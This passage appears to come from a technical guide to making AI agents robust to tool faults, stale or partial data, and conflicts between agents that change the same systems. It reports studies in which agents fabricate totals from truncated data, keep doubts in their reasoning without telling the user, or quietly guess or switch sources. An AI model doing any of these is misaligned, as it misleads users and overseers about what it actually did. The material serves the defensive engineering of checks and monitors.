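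A more elaborate approach is to plan the whole recovery. In *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built software that keeps a list of everything that could have happened, given the evidence so far. It blocks any action that would break a rule in even one of these cases. A planner then looks several steps ahead and recommends whether to check, wait, retry, undo something or hand over to a person.

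A test of the planner's advice used two small models, gpt-oss-20b and GLM-4.7-Flash. Both had the same evidence and safety checks with and without the advice. With it, the agents completed 30 of 58 cases in a way that the evidence could confirm, compared with 9 without it. They proposed 123 unsafe actions with the advice and 317 without it, and the software blocked them all.

The advice clearly helped these models, but it may not need to come from a planner. In a separate test without a language model, the planner and two sets of fixed rules each completed 28 of 37 cases. One set of rules checked and waited where necessary. The planner saved about 2% in simulated fees compared with the other set, but took 9.5 seconds of computing time instead of 0.14. The researchers didn't test whether the models would have done as well with advice from the fixed rules. The planner was also given every possible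 outcome and delay in advance, which a real payment service wouldn't provide.

The four-step procedure is therefore a sensible place for the shop to start. The harness can carry out most of it using the information in the inventory, and the model can handle the rest.

### When the outcome stays unknown

Some outcomes will remain unknown whatever the agent does. Trofimov and Novikov point out that the tool has to provide a way to resolve the uncertainty, such as a lasting receipt, a status lookup or a safe way to repeat the request. If the write was a payment, issuing a refund doesn't avoid the problem, because the agent doesn't yet know whether there is a payment to refund.

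The agent should then hand the case to a person. Besides the usual account of what it has and hasn't done, it should give the time of the request, the request's key, when that key expires and the checks it has already made, so that the person can look for that particular request.

Until the clerk has an answer, the harness should keep the order marked "payment uncertain" and block any new charge for it. Otherwise another agent might see the order as unpaid and submit another charge with a new key.

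## Detecting wrong, partial or outdated data

A silent fault gives the agent no warning, so the data itself needs checking. The right check depends on what is wrong:

| Case | Example in the shop | Check | If the check fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted value | The order lookup returns a total of €8 instead of €80 | Types, ranges and sums | Read the record again, and don't charge the card until the total is right |
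| Truncated result | The order has 12 items, but the lookup returns 10 | Compare the number of rows with a separate total | Fetch the rest, or report the result as partial |
| Outdated value | A cache still holds the customer's old address | Timestamp or version number | Read from the original source |
| Sources that disagree | The order record shows "unpaid", but the payment service lists a payment | A written rule for which source counts | Follow the rule and tell a clerk about the mismatch |

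The harness should run these checks wherever it can, because agents often use bad data without questioning it.

### How often agents notice

*Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024) showed early on that language models too readily accept wrong tool results that arrive without an error message. According to Kraishan, the models in the study often accepted the output of a deliberately faulty calculator, although a short warning in the prompt helped.

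Kraishan studied the same problem in longer tasks, running 1,920 trials of six models on 24 tasks. The software produced plausible wrong values by changing a number by 20 to 60%, dropping an item from a list or replacing a field. Agents noticed explicit errors much more often than wrong values (91.3% against 58.8%). They reported a problem more often than in trials where the call had succeeded, by 64.5 percentage points after an explicit error but only 32 after a wrong value.

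In a separate set of trials, the prompt told two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 to consider after every call whether the result was what they expected. This instruction made no difference, as they noticed 59.6% of wrong values with it and 60.6% without it. The trials tested only one prompt on one model family. The models in *Tools Fail* judged a single output on request, which is probably easier than spotting an error in the middle of a task.

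Stronger models also miss many wrong values. In *RITE*, ten models took over e-commerce tasks in which an earlier step had left a plausible error. Claude Opus 4.8 noticed the error in 33.6% of runs and GPT-5.5 in 28.0%, and the other eight did worse. The error cut Opus 4.8's success rate from 76.5% to 40.3%. The detection rates are lower than Kraishan's partly because an error counted as noticed only if the agent also acted on it.

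Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, put wrong answers into web search results. On average, 14 models repeated the wrong answer 68.0% of the time when it had once been correct or was easy to confuse with the right one, but only 12.6% of the time when it was unrelated. In a smaller test, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 repeated about half of the plausible wrong answers, and still did so 33% to 40% of the time on questions they had answered correctly without searching.

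There is less evidence on newer models. *AgentFaultBench* (2026) tested how well Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol recover from tool faults and found that extra feedback did not help, but it used only three related tasks, too few for a firm conclusion.

### Checking individual values

The simplest checks look at one field at a time. In the shop, an order total must be a number above zero, and a quantity must be a whole number. Checks that compare fields find more errors. A total of €8 is possible, but not for an order with €75 of goods and €5 for shipping.

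A developer can write such rules by hand or derive them from past results. Panthi and Abdelfattah used software to find properties that held in every clean run, such as positive prices, dates in the right order and a fixed set of status values. On difficult ToolMaze tasks, the resulting rules flagged 79.6% of silent faults and wrongly flagged 1.39% of good results.

When faults are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can make most alarms false. Suppose 10 of 10,000 results are wrong. The rules would flag about 8 of those and 139 good ones, so almost 95% of the alarms would be false. An alarm from a learned rule is therefore a good reason to read the value again, but not to abandon the task.

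The rules also did worse on faults modelled on real production incidents, flagging about 46% of them. They caught 25 of 30 faults that affected structured values, but only 6 of 27 hidden inside plausible text. A rule can reject an impossible value, such as a negative price, but it can't detect a wrong street name that looks plausible.

Wrong categories are similarly hard to detect. In *RITE*, agents noticed about a third of shifted numbers but only a tenth of categories that were too broad or too narrow. For example, the label "blockchain" is a valid interest, so it looks wrong only to someone who knows that the user watches local sports. To catch errors like this, the harness needs a second source, such as the warehouse's own list of item numbers.

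### Truncated results

Missing data is particularly dangerous because every value the agent receives may be correct. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, tested four agents in 2,100 runs with faults, using real files, databases and a local web server. They compared each final answer with the known truth and separated honest reports of failure from fabrications, meaning wrong or unsupported answers stated as fact. Depending on the model, 6% to 26% of runs ended in a fabrication. The type of fault made even more difference than the model:

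| Fault | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Malformed output | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| Database locked | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% |

In one run, the agent had to add up the revenue in a set of rows, but the read returned only half of them. The agent reported $32,000 as the total "across all rows", when the true total was $48,750. A row count would have caught the error, but checking the arithmetic would not, because the agent had correctly added up the rows it received.

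The harness has to get the expected count from somewhere other than the truncated result, such as a separate count query, a total reported by the service or, in the shop, the number of items stored with the order. A result of exactly 100 or 1,000 rows is also suspicious, because it may have hit a page limit.

Telling agents to be honest doesn't solve this problem. When Kaynar and colleagues told the agents to report missing data and never make up a value, fabrications fell from 17.3% to 13.7% overall. The rate stayed at about 40% with partial data, presumably because the agents hadn't noticed that anything was missing.

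Public services truncate results too. Of the 14 research databases that *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* could test for truncation, 6 returned fewer records than requested, without an error. *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, 2026) confirmed 91 silent failures in 15 scientific tools, most often missing data or fields. The agent in that study generally told the user about explicit errors but often didn't mention that results might be incomplete. The study tested for suspected faults, so the 91 cases don't show how often such failures occur in normal use.

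A service can also return too much. Of the 15 databases in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement*, 10 ignored at least one misnamed filter and returned the unfiltered count, which was up to 691 times too large. The harness can detect this with two extra queries. Suppose the shop has 400 German orders and the agent asks how many of them are unpaid:

unpaid German orders + other German orders = all German orders

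If the filter works, the two filtered counts might be 60 and 340, which add up to the total of 400. If the service ignores the payment filter, both filtered queries return 400, and their sum of 800 doesn't match the total. The check assumes that every order has a payment status and that no new orders arrive between the queries.

### Checking the final answer

Kaynar and colleagues also built a monitor around Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model than any of the agents. Once an error has appeared in a run, the monitor reviews every further step and can advise the agent. It also has four ways of checking the final answer, the first three of which use ordinary code:

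1. Look for the answer's main values in the tool outputs, and object if none of them appears there.
2. If the answer contains no value to check, ask the agent to restate its result.
3. If the answer is a sum, average or count, recompute it from the rows the agent retrieved.
4. For the remaining answers, ask a language model whether the agent has answered a different question from the one the user asked.

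The recomputation runs before the first check can flag an answer, because a correct total may not appear in any tool output. When a check fails, the agent receives a correction and can revise its answer once.

With the monitor, correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3% of runs, and fabrications fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. Without the fourth check, correct answers rose only to 54.7% and fabrications fell only to 13.4%. Some of the gain may come from the stronger model's advice during the run rather than from the final checks. An earlier version, which only asked a model whether the answer was fabricated, rejected 39 correct answers along with 46 wrong ones.

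The monitor helped least with partial data, where fabrications fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. It activates only after a visible error, so it never acted in 224 of the 324 runs with partial data. Recomputing the total doesn't help either, because in the revenue example the monitor would add up the same half of the rows and get $32,000 again. Counting the rows when the data arrives would catch this problem.

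### Whether reasoning helps

Two of these studies seem to disagree about reasoning. In Kraishan's, reasoning models noticed fewer faults than ordinary models from the same family. In the fabrication study, agents gave more false answers when the researchers removed their written reasoning. But the studies compared different things:

| | Noticing study | Fabrication study |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Reasoning and ordinary versions from three model families | The same agents with and without written reasoning |
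| Models | Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek R1 and V3, Qwen3 | Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V4, Llama 3.1 8B and 70B |
| Tasks | Simulated services, such as travel booking and trading | Real files, databases and a local web server |
| Measure | Whether the agent wrote that something was wrong | Whether the final answer was correct, fabricated or an honest failure |
| Result with more reasoning | Noticing fell by 9.3 points, with no clear change in recovery | Fabrications fell by 8.3 points, with no change in correct answers |

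A reasoning model may spot a problem in its private reasoning and not mention it afterwards. Kraishan counted such cases as unnoticed and lists this as a limitation.

Yang and colleagues' results suggest that models often notice a conflict without telling the user. When two Qwen3 reasoning models gave a wrong answer from a faulty code tool, their reasoning had mentioned a conflict in 88% and 96% of cases. Yet across all the models, only 4.2% of answers that repeated wrong search or code results warned the user. The reasoning versions of Qwen3 also repeated wrong search results less often than the ordinary versions (63% against 82% for the smaller model). Qwen3 had the largest drop in noticing of any family in Kraishan's study, so unspoken doubts could explain much of that drop.

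The two findings are therefore compatible, and it makes sense to let an agent write out its reasoning. But extra reasoning doesn't replace data checks. When Panthi and Abdelfattah gave two DeepSeek V4 models a large reasoning budget, the models completed 27 of 160 tasks with silent faults, the same number as without it.

### Outdated values

Outdated data often comes from a lagging copy of a database or from a cache, which stores earlier answers to save time. *ChurnBench* (2026) found that an agent's data doesn't become more outdated as its cache gets older if the cache refreshes on a schedule. The risk depends on the time between refreshes and how often the data changes.

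If changes occur at random and reads are spread evenly, the share of reads that return an outdated value is:

outdated share = 1 − (1 − e^(−rT)) / (rT)

Here T is the time between refreshes and r is the average number of changes per unit of time. When rT is small, the share is roughly rT / 2. With made-up rates of change for the shop, this gives:

| Value | Average rate of change | Outdated with hourly refresh | Outdated with daily refresh |
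|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery address | Once in 100 days | 0.02% | 0.5% |
| Price | Once a week | 0.3% | 7% |
| Stock level | Ten times a day | 18% | 90% |

An hourly cache might be good enough for prices, but the agent should read stock levels directly. The formula underestimates how often a cached address will be outdated, because customers often correct a mistake soon after ordering, while the agent is working on the order.

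An agent usually can't tell how old a value is from the value alone. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) used test data in which the old and current versions of a fact differed only in the value, so only their order of arrival showed which was current. *RITE* left outdated values out of its tests because its agents would have had no evidence for recognising them. Each result therefore needs a version number or the time when the original source last confirmed the value. The time of the cache's reply doesn't help, because a cache can return last week's address with today's date.

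Agents may ignore the date of data even when a tool provides it. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) tested five agents on finding India's current population with a tool that returned the 2011 census figure of 1.21 billion, along with its year. Three agents presented this figure as current, while the other two gave the 2024 estimate of about 1.43 billion. Each agent passed between four and six of the ten tasks with outdated data. The models were mostly small or older, but these results are another reason to enforce a maximum data age in the harness.

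Repeating the call rarely helps with outdated data, because the same cache usually returns the same result. With retries, the weakest agent in that study improved from 3 to 10 passes out of 10 on timeouts, but fell from 4 to 3 on outdated data. The harness should bypass the cache or read from the main database instead.

A cache that matches requests by their wording can't detect when a stored answer has gone out of date, as *Evaluating Temporal Semantic Caching and Workflow Optimization in Agentic Plan-Execute Pipelines* (2026) points out. "Yesterday's orders" means something different each day, so the harness should replace "yesterday" with the actual date before looking in the cache. Skipping the cache is safest for reads that determine a write, such as the address lookup before a shipment booking, although another agent could still change the address after the read.

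### When sources disagree

If two sources give different values, the harness needs a rule for which one counts. The rule should cover each kind of information separately, because no system is the best source for everything:

| Information | Source that counts |
|---|---|
| Whether the customer has paid | Payment service |
| Where to send the parcel | Order record in the main database |
| Whether an item is in stock | Warehouse system |
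| Where the parcel is | Carrier |

Without a rule for resolving conflicts, models decide for themselves which source to follow. *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026) gave models conflicting evidence and found that they followed the more recent source more consistently than the one described as more reliable. In the shop, this could easily lead a model to follow the wrong source. A clerk may have saved the order record a minute ago without changing its payment status, but the payment service still has better evidence of whether money moved.

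Labelling data as unreliable does little to stop agents from repeating it. When Yang and colleagues marked wrong search results as having low reliability, the share of those results that agents repeated fell only from 75.4% to 70.3%. Bronder (2026), in *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, gave Claude Opus 5 a record with a false code for an item. The model repeated the code in 14 of 24 trials, and in 15 of 24 when the record included a note that nobody had checked it. The harness should therefore apply the rule itself and give the agent the resulting value, with a note about the mismatch.

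Bronder was concerned about agents that save a guess to memory and later read it back as fact. When an agent's notes conflict with the system they describe, the agent should always trust the system. In a separate run, Claude Opus 5 could look up the code with an independent tool. It did so in all 96 trials and gave no false answers. The instructions also differed, so the tool may not fully explain the result, but a reliable way to check looks much more useful than a warning label.

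Sometimes no source has clear authority, and the harness has to weigh several. *When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools* (2026) cites a standard method for yes-or-no questions, which gives each independent source a weight based on its accuracy p:

weight = ln(p / (1 − p))

A source that is right 99% of the time gets a weight of 4.6, and one that is right 90% of the time gets 2.2, so the better source just outweighs two of the weaker ones that agree with each other. These weights work only if the sources err independently. Two tools that read from the same lagging copy will both be wrong at the same time, so they should count as one source.

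The agent's report should also name the source it used. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) tested 11 agents with broken tools and missing files, and found that they often guessed, simulated a result or switched to another source without telling the user.

### What to do when a check fails

The harness should usually start by reading the value again, from the original source if possible. In *RITE*, a repeated call could return the correct value. Agents that noticed a problem and called the tool again completed 65.5% of their tasks, compared with 38.7% for those that noticed but didn't repeat the call. When prompted to question every result, three models noticed more errors and repeated more calls, but task success rose only slightly, and not at all for Claude Opus 4.8. Some agents obtained the right value and then replaced it with their own assumption.

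If the second read also fails the check, the harness can either warn the agent or withhold the value. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement* compared these options on tasks where a service silently returned wrong counts. These are the shares of runs that ended in a wrong answer:

| Model | No check | Warning | Warning, and the agent may answer "cannot be determined" | Value withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
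| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.4% | 11.3% | 2.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 62.3% | 53.9% | 35.9% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 59.0% | 63.2% | 45.1% | 1.4% |
| Average of seven open models | 74.0% | 70.1% | 18.2% | 1.7% |

A warning was nearly enough to stop Sol from using the number, but Terra and Luna often used it anyway. Withholding the number worked for every model, though the agents seldom found the right count and mostly replied that they couldn't determine it. The check also misses faults that leave the counts consistent with each other. On six new kinds of fault, the harness alone reduced wrong answers from 61.1% of cases to 24.5%.

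Withholding bad data can also help an agent answer correctly if it has another way to find the answer. Kaynar and colleagues replaced partial data with a message that the data was unavailable and changed nothing else. Fabrications fell from 35.2% to 16.0%, and correct answers rose from 42.0% to 60.5%. A harness that finds too few rows should therefore return an error instead of the incomplete list.

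Withholding a value makes sense only when the check is reliable. If the items and shipping don't add up to the order total, something is certainly wrong. If a total is higher than any the shop has seen before, the order may just be large, so a warning is enough. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement* estimates the false-alarm rate of a learned rule as 1 / (n + 2), where n is the number of clean examples the rule has held for. Its method withholds a value only if this estimate is at most 1%, which requires at least 98 clean examples.

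The harness also shouldn't repair a value on its own unless it can confirm the result. On the same six new kinds of fault, a version that recounted the records by another route raised the number of correct answers from 41 to 79, but also raised the number of wrong ones from 53 to 102. It marked 49 of its wrong repairs as verified, so a user couldn't have told them from correct answers.

If a check fails before a write, it should block the action that depends on the value. For example, the agent shouldn't charge the card if the total is wrong, or book the shipment if it can't confirm the address. The clerk handling the order then needs to know which value failed, where it came from and what the check expected. In a report, partial data may still be useful if the agent describes it accurately, for example as "$32,000 from half of the rows".

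## Coordinating agents that change the same system

Suppose the shop adds a second agent to handle customers' requests while the first closes orders. If both open order 1042 at about the same time, the order can end up wrong even if every tool works and neither agent makes a mistake.

One possible problem is again a stale view, for example if the closing agent books a shipment to an address that the service agent has just changed. The other is a lost update, where one agent's change wipes out another's. This can happen if each agent saves the whole order record:

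| Step | Closing agent | Service agent | Record afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the record | | Unpaid, old address |
| 2 | | Reads the record | Unpaid, old address |
| 3 | Saves it with the status "paid" | | Paid, old address |
| 4 | | Saves it with the new address | Unpaid, new address |

The last save puts "unpaid" back into the record, and neither agent gets an error. Another agent might then charge the customer again. Saving only the changed field would prevent this, but two agents can still overwrite each other's changes to the same field. If both agents read a store credit balance of €20 and add €10, each saves €30, and the customer loses €10. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (Khan, 2026) reproduced a silent overwrite of this kind, called a lost update, in deer-flow, a widely used agent application from ByteDance.

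Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many failures blamed on poor communication between agents are really conflicts of this kind. A tool call often takes milliseconds, but an agent may think for seconds or minutes between reading a value and acting on it, which gives others much more time to change it.

### A conflict on a live cluster

Lyu and colleagues measured a conflict between agents on a cluster run by Kubernetes, software that manages services across a group of machines. A faulty update had given three services the wrong image (the packaged software a service runs). One agent had to find and repair all three. Another had to prepare a canary for one of them, called geo. A canary is a trial copy of a service that later receives a small share of live traffic.

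| Time | Action | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Start | The repair agent lists the services and finds three with the wrong image | The canary isn't on the list, because it doesn't exist yet |
| 4.5 seconds | The canary agent reads which image geo uses | It gets the faulty one |
| 6.1 seconds | The canary agent creates the canary | The canary has the faulty image |
| 8.2 seconds | The repair agent fixes the three services | The canary keeps the faulty image |

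Both agents reported success. The repair agent saw the canary in its final check but judged it outside its task. The canary wasn't running yet, so the fault would have stayed hidden until the next release sent live traffic to the canary.

If the repair agent had run first, the canary agent would have copied the repaired image. If the canary agent had run first, the repair agent would have found and fixed all four faulty images. Either order would have left the canary with the right image, so the actual result matches neither. This run was not serializable, because a serializable run has the same result as running the agents one after another in some order.

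Serializability doesn't guarantee the result the shop wants. If one agent cancels an order while another closes it, the customer may get a refund or a parcel, depending on which request goes first. Both outcomes can be serializable, so the shop still has to decide which request takes priority.

### The main options

There are five common ways to keep agents from interfering with each other:

| Method | Cost | Conflicts it misses |
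|---|---|---|
| Run one agent at a time | No time saved | None between agents, if each starts from current data |
| Give each agent its own area to write in | Someone has to know in advance what each agent will change | Changes to data that an agent only reads |
| Give each agent its own copy and merge later | Conflicts appear only after the work is finished | Changes that fit together as text but don't work together |
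| Lock data while an agent uses it | Waiting and deadlocks | Anything an agent uses without a lock |
| Check versions when an agent writes | Repeated work after a conflict | Changes to anything the check leaves out |

Separate write areas would not have helped in the Kubernetes case. The repair agent changed only existing services and the canary agent only created a new one, so they never wrote to the same object. They conflicted because the repair agent changed something the canary agent had already read and was relying on.

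### Why clean merges can fail

Coding agents often get separate copies of the files, which someone merges at the end with Git, a version control program. Git reports a conflict if two agents changed the same lines, but it doesn't check whether the combined program works.

*Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) gives an example with a price list. One agent speeds up price lookups by adding a cache, and makes the existing update function clear the cached price. Meanwhile, another agent adds a function for bulk price changes that writes straight to the database. Each change works alone, and the two merge without a conflict. But after a bulk change lowers a price from 100 to 80, the combined program still returns the cached price of 100.

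One test of this kind of failure used functions from Django, a toolkit for building websites. A script changed a function, for example by renaming it, while an agent running GPT-5.5 wrote code that called the old version. The merged code failed in 105 of 108 runs. When the agent received a short message describing the change, it avoided this failure in 89 of 108 runs. That message was complete and accurate, but a message from an agent that is still working might not be.

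Xia and colleagues designed those tasks to fail. They also gave agents 417 pairs of tasks based on changes that Django's developers had already reviewed and accepted, and found a conflict in only 1 of 834 runs. The review may have removed any conflicts, so neither figure shows how often conflicts occur in everyday work. The practical lesson is to run the tests on the combined code as well as on each agent's part.

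Many systems can't be copied. The shop, for example, can't give each agent its own copy of the payment service and merge the payments later.

### Locks

A lock reserves something for the agent that holds it. In the standard method for making runs serializable, an agent takes a shared lock on everything it reads and an exclusive lock on everything it writes, and keeps them until it finishes. A database transaction usually holds its locks for milliseconds, but an agent may hold them for minutes while it thinks.

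Two agents can also deadlock, with each waiting for the other. When Lyu and colleagues ran the Kubernetes case with locks, the agents deadlocked after about 16 seconds. The repair agent had locked the list of services for reading, so the canary agent couldn't add to it. The canary agent had locked geo for reading, so the repair agent couldn't fix it. The software cancelled the canary agent's work and restarted that agent. The final state was correct, but the run took 53.1 seconds, compared with 50.2 for running the agents one after the other.

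Agents are also bad at managing locks themselves. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin describes how Cursor, which makes a coding tool, let agents claim tasks in a shared file. Some agents kept the lock too long or never released it, and others changed the file without taking the lock. Twenty agents got about as much done as two or three. The harness should therefore take and release locks for the agents, and each lock should expire in case the agent crashes while holding it.

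### Version checks

With a version check, agents don't wait, and the database looks for a conflict when an agent writes. Suppose order 1042 is at version 7 when both agents read it. The closing agent asks the database to save "paid" only if the record is still at version 7. It is, so the save succeeds and the record moves to version 8. The service agent's save also requires version 7, so the database rejects it. The service agent then rereads the record and adds the new address to the current version, so both changes are kept.

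A compare-and-swap applies a write only if the data hasn't changed since the caller read it. Web services can support this with an ETag, a version label sent with each reply. The caller sends the label back in the `If-Match` header when it writes, and the service rejects the write if the label is out of date. Kubernetes has a similar field, `resourceVersion`.

Software has to check a record and write to it in a single step. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* on 16 operations, such as deleting a file or revoking a user's role. In one version, the software checked the record, then wrote to it in a separate step without confirming that it was still unchanged. When another change landed between the check and the write, 45.5% of attempts ended in an unsafe write, the same rate as with no check.

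The harness should also keep track of the version number, because a model may copy it wrongly. When the check relied on the number in the model's request, 4.9% of attempts led to an unsafe write because the model's wrong number happened to match the new version. When the harness recorded the number, there were no unsafe writes. The three models in this comparison were small, and one of them made nearly all the errors, so a stronger model may copy the number reliably. Still, having the harness record it takes almost no extra work.

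Version checks can also block writes after harmless changes. If someone adds a note to an order, its version goes up, although the note has nothing to do with the payment. Zheng and colleagues found that a version check blocked 80% of writes that followed a harmless change, while a check of the conditions that made the action safe blocked none of them. In the shop, the condition for setting an order to "paid" might be that nobody has cancelled it or changed its total. But this kind of check covers only the conditions its developer thought to include, and it missed all five hazards that the researchers had left out.

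An ordinary version check also covers only the record being written. It would not have helped in the Kubernetes case, because the canary was new and had no earlier version to compare. The software would also have had to check the version of geo, which the canary agent had only read.

### The cost of starting over

The traditional response to a failed check is to discard the work and start again. Suppose others make conflicting changes at random, at an average rate of r per minute, and a run lasts T minutes. The chance that the run meets at least one conflict is:

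chance of a conflict = 1 − e^(−rT)

A run succeeds only if it meets no conflict, which has a probability of e^(−rT). The average number of attempts is therefore e^(rT). With 0.05 conflicting changes a minute, or one every 20 minutes, this gives:

| Length of one run | Chance of a conflict | Average attempts | Average total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 milliseconds | 1 in 120,000 | 1.00 | 10 milliseconds |
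| 1 minute | 5% | 1.05 | 1.05 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 39% | 1.65 | 16.5 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 78% | 4.5 | 2.2 hours |
| 1 hour | 95% | 20 | 20 hours |

The method works well for ten-millisecond database transactions because they almost never have to restart. It is impractical for an agent that runs for an hour. Restarting as soon as a conflict occurs, instead of at the end, lowers the average time to finish to 13 minutes for a ten-minute run and about 6.4 hours for an hour-long run.

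The conflict rate also grows with the number of agents. If five other agents each make conflicting changes at a rate of 0.05 a minute, a ten-minute run has a 92% chance of a conflict and takes about 12 attempts on average to finish without one. These figures apply only if every conflict makes the whole run worthless, but often only a small part of the work depends on the changed value.

### How CoAgent repairs only what changed

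CoAgent, the software that Lyu and colleagues built, tells an agent what has changed and lets it repair the affected part. It sits between the agents and their tools and works like this:

1. Before the agents start, CoAgent puts them in a fixed order. In the Kubernetes case, the repair agent comes first and the canary agent second.
2. CoAgent filters every read by this order, so an agent sees changes made by agents ahead of it but not by those behind it. To do this, CoAgent keeps earlier copies of files and earlier results of commands. If neither is possible, it undoes the later changes and tells the agents that made them.
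3. Writes take effect immediately. If an agent further back has already changed the same object, CoAgent undoes that change, applies the new write and then puts the change back on top. If the later change simply replaced the old value, CoAgent only records the earlier write, since it would make no difference to the result.
4. When an agent changes something that an agent further back has already read, CoAgent sends the agent further back a notice. Notices never go in the other direction.
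5. The agent that receives the notice decides whether the change matters and repairs only the work that depended on the old value. It can't finish while it has unread notices.

In the Kubernetes case, the canary agent received a notice when the repair agent fixed geo. It read geo again, saw that only the canary's image was wrong, and corrected it with one command, 6.4 seconds after the repair. The whole run took 32.8 seconds, one second longer than the uncoordinated run that left the wrong image in place.

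Notices go only one way because two agents could otherwise keep correcting each other forever. Suppose x and y are both 16. One agent has to set x to half of y, and the other has to set y to half of x. If they work at the same time, both write 8. If each is then notified of the other's change, both write 4, then 2, and so on. With a fixed order, the first agent sets x to 8 and stops. The second sets y to 8, is notified that x has changed to 8, corrects y to 4 and stops. Running the agents one after the other also gives x = 8 and y = 4.

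CoAgent delays any write it can't undo, such as a payment or an email to a customer, until every agent earlier in the sequence has finished. This would be a serious drawback for the shop, where closing an order starts with a charge. If all the closing agents shared one fixed sequence, each would have to wait for those ahead of it, even if they were closing unrelated orders.

### What the proof assumes

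Lyu and colleagues prove that a finished run is serializable under three assumptions:

1. Each agent would complete its task correctly if it ran alone, whichever order the agents ran in.
2. Agents act on the shared system only through registered tools, which touch nothing beyond what they declare. Agents also deal with each notice before their next action.
3. After a notice, an agent correctly judges whether the change matters and repairs exactly the work that depended on it.

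The proof rules out loops of dependencies. In the uncoordinated Kubernetes run, the repair agent's list of services was complete only if the repair agent went first, but the canary agent's copy of the image was current only if the canary agent went first, so no order satisfied both. With CoAgent, once all repairs are complete, an agent can depend only on agents ahead of it in the fixed order, so that order satisfies every dependency.

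The second assumption is hard to meet when an agent has an unrestricted command line, because the agent can read anything without CoAgent detecting it. A helper agent therefore builds tools on request, each of which declares what it reads and writes. Over 71 tasks on live clusters, it built 25 tools. The agent that used them completed 63 tasks, compared with 45 for an agent with an ordinary command line. This test shows that such tools can be practical, but it didn't involve competing agents, so it didn't test whether the tools prevent conflicts.

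### How CoAgent performed

The main test used ten pairs of conflicting tasks, with ten runs of each pair under every method. All the agents ran DeepSeek V4 Flash. Speeds and token use are relative to running the two agents one after the other:

| Method | Speed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| No coordination | About 1.5× | Correct in only 13% of runs |
| Locks | 1.04× | 0.81 deadlocks per run |
| Restart after a conflict | 0.93× | 0.95 restarts per run, and 1.83× the tokens |
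| CoAgent | 1.4× | Correctness about 5% below serial runs, and 1.15× the tokens |

Locks and restarts made the results far more reliable than they were without coordination, but removed almost all the benefit of working in parallel. CoAgent kept most of the speed. In 5 of its 100 runs, an agent received a notice and wrongly decided that the change didn't matter, which broke the third assumption. A stronger model might make this mistake less often, but the experiment didn't include one.

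The results come from tests with two agents at a time, one small model and hand-built conflicts. Locks and restarts would add much less overhead where conflicts are rare. With many agents, one change could trigger notices to dozens of others, and each would have to spend time deciding whether the change matters. The restart method was also a weak baseline for CoAgent, because it made an agent repeat its whole task after any conflict.

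### Checking everything an agent has read

*Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces STORM, which is built for coding agents that share one set of files. STORM records the version of every file an agent reads and rejects the agent's write if any of those files has changed, even if the agent is writing to a different one. The agent keeps its context and receives the current content and a list of what changed, so it has to redo only that edit instead of restarting completely. It also gets a short reservation on the file so that two agents don't keep blocking each other.

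The researchers compared STORM with a single agent and with four agents that worked on separate copies. In each of 16 Python projects, the agents had to write missing code. These are the average shares of tests passed per project:

| Model | One agent | Separate copies | STORM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.4% | 63.8% | 82.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 75.3% | 57.4% | 70.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65.2% | 44.0% | 63.2% |

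STORM clearly beat separate copies with every model, but it beat the single agent only with Claude. When the researchers pooled all the tests, which gives large projects more weight, STORM came first with all three models. Part of its lead over the single agent may come from doing more work, because the single agent had 100 steps while each of STORM's four coding agents had up to 80 per task.

More agents also helped. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, raising the limit from two coding agents to eight increased the average from 71.3% to 87.1% in about the same time, but also raised the cost from $199 to $429. Dividing the work became harder too, as the share of first tasks that overlapped with another agent's files rose from 21.7% with a limit of four agents to 35.1% with a limit of eight.

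Separate copies may still be better than sharing files without checks. Yang and colleagues cite results for another system, CAID, where agents with separate copies scored 63.3%, a single agent 57.2% and agents that shared files 55.5%. In the STORM study, however, agents that shared files, with instructions to stay within their own files, scored 65.4%, about as well as agents with separate copies, which scored 63.8%. The evidence for checking writes to shared files is therefore more consistent than the evidence for separate copies.

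*S-Bus* (Khan, 2026) applies a similar check to data that agents fetch over the web. The software logs each item an agent fetches and rejects the agent's next write if any of those items has changed since. In a test where agents planned data systems, 590 of 639 writes were based on differing views of the shared data with the check off, compared with none of 638 with it on.

But S-Bus observes only what an agent fetches, and agents also use information already in their context. Within a single step, it could observe only 26.1% of the items that agents used. Keeping the log for a whole session raises this share, but Khan estimates that it stays below 70%. A harness that monitors every tool call could track more, but it still couldn't determine which items in the model's context the model had relied on.

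Preventing overwrites doesn't make the combined work consistent, either. When several agents wrote to one shared text, every result contained contradictions when the agents used S-Bus, compared with 85.6% when they didn't. S-Bus kept every agent's contribution, including contradictory ones. When each agent had its own part to write, the check made no difference to coherence. An agent or a person therefore has to reconcile jointly written text, whatever check the software uses to prevent overwrites.

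### Finding conflicts in the logs

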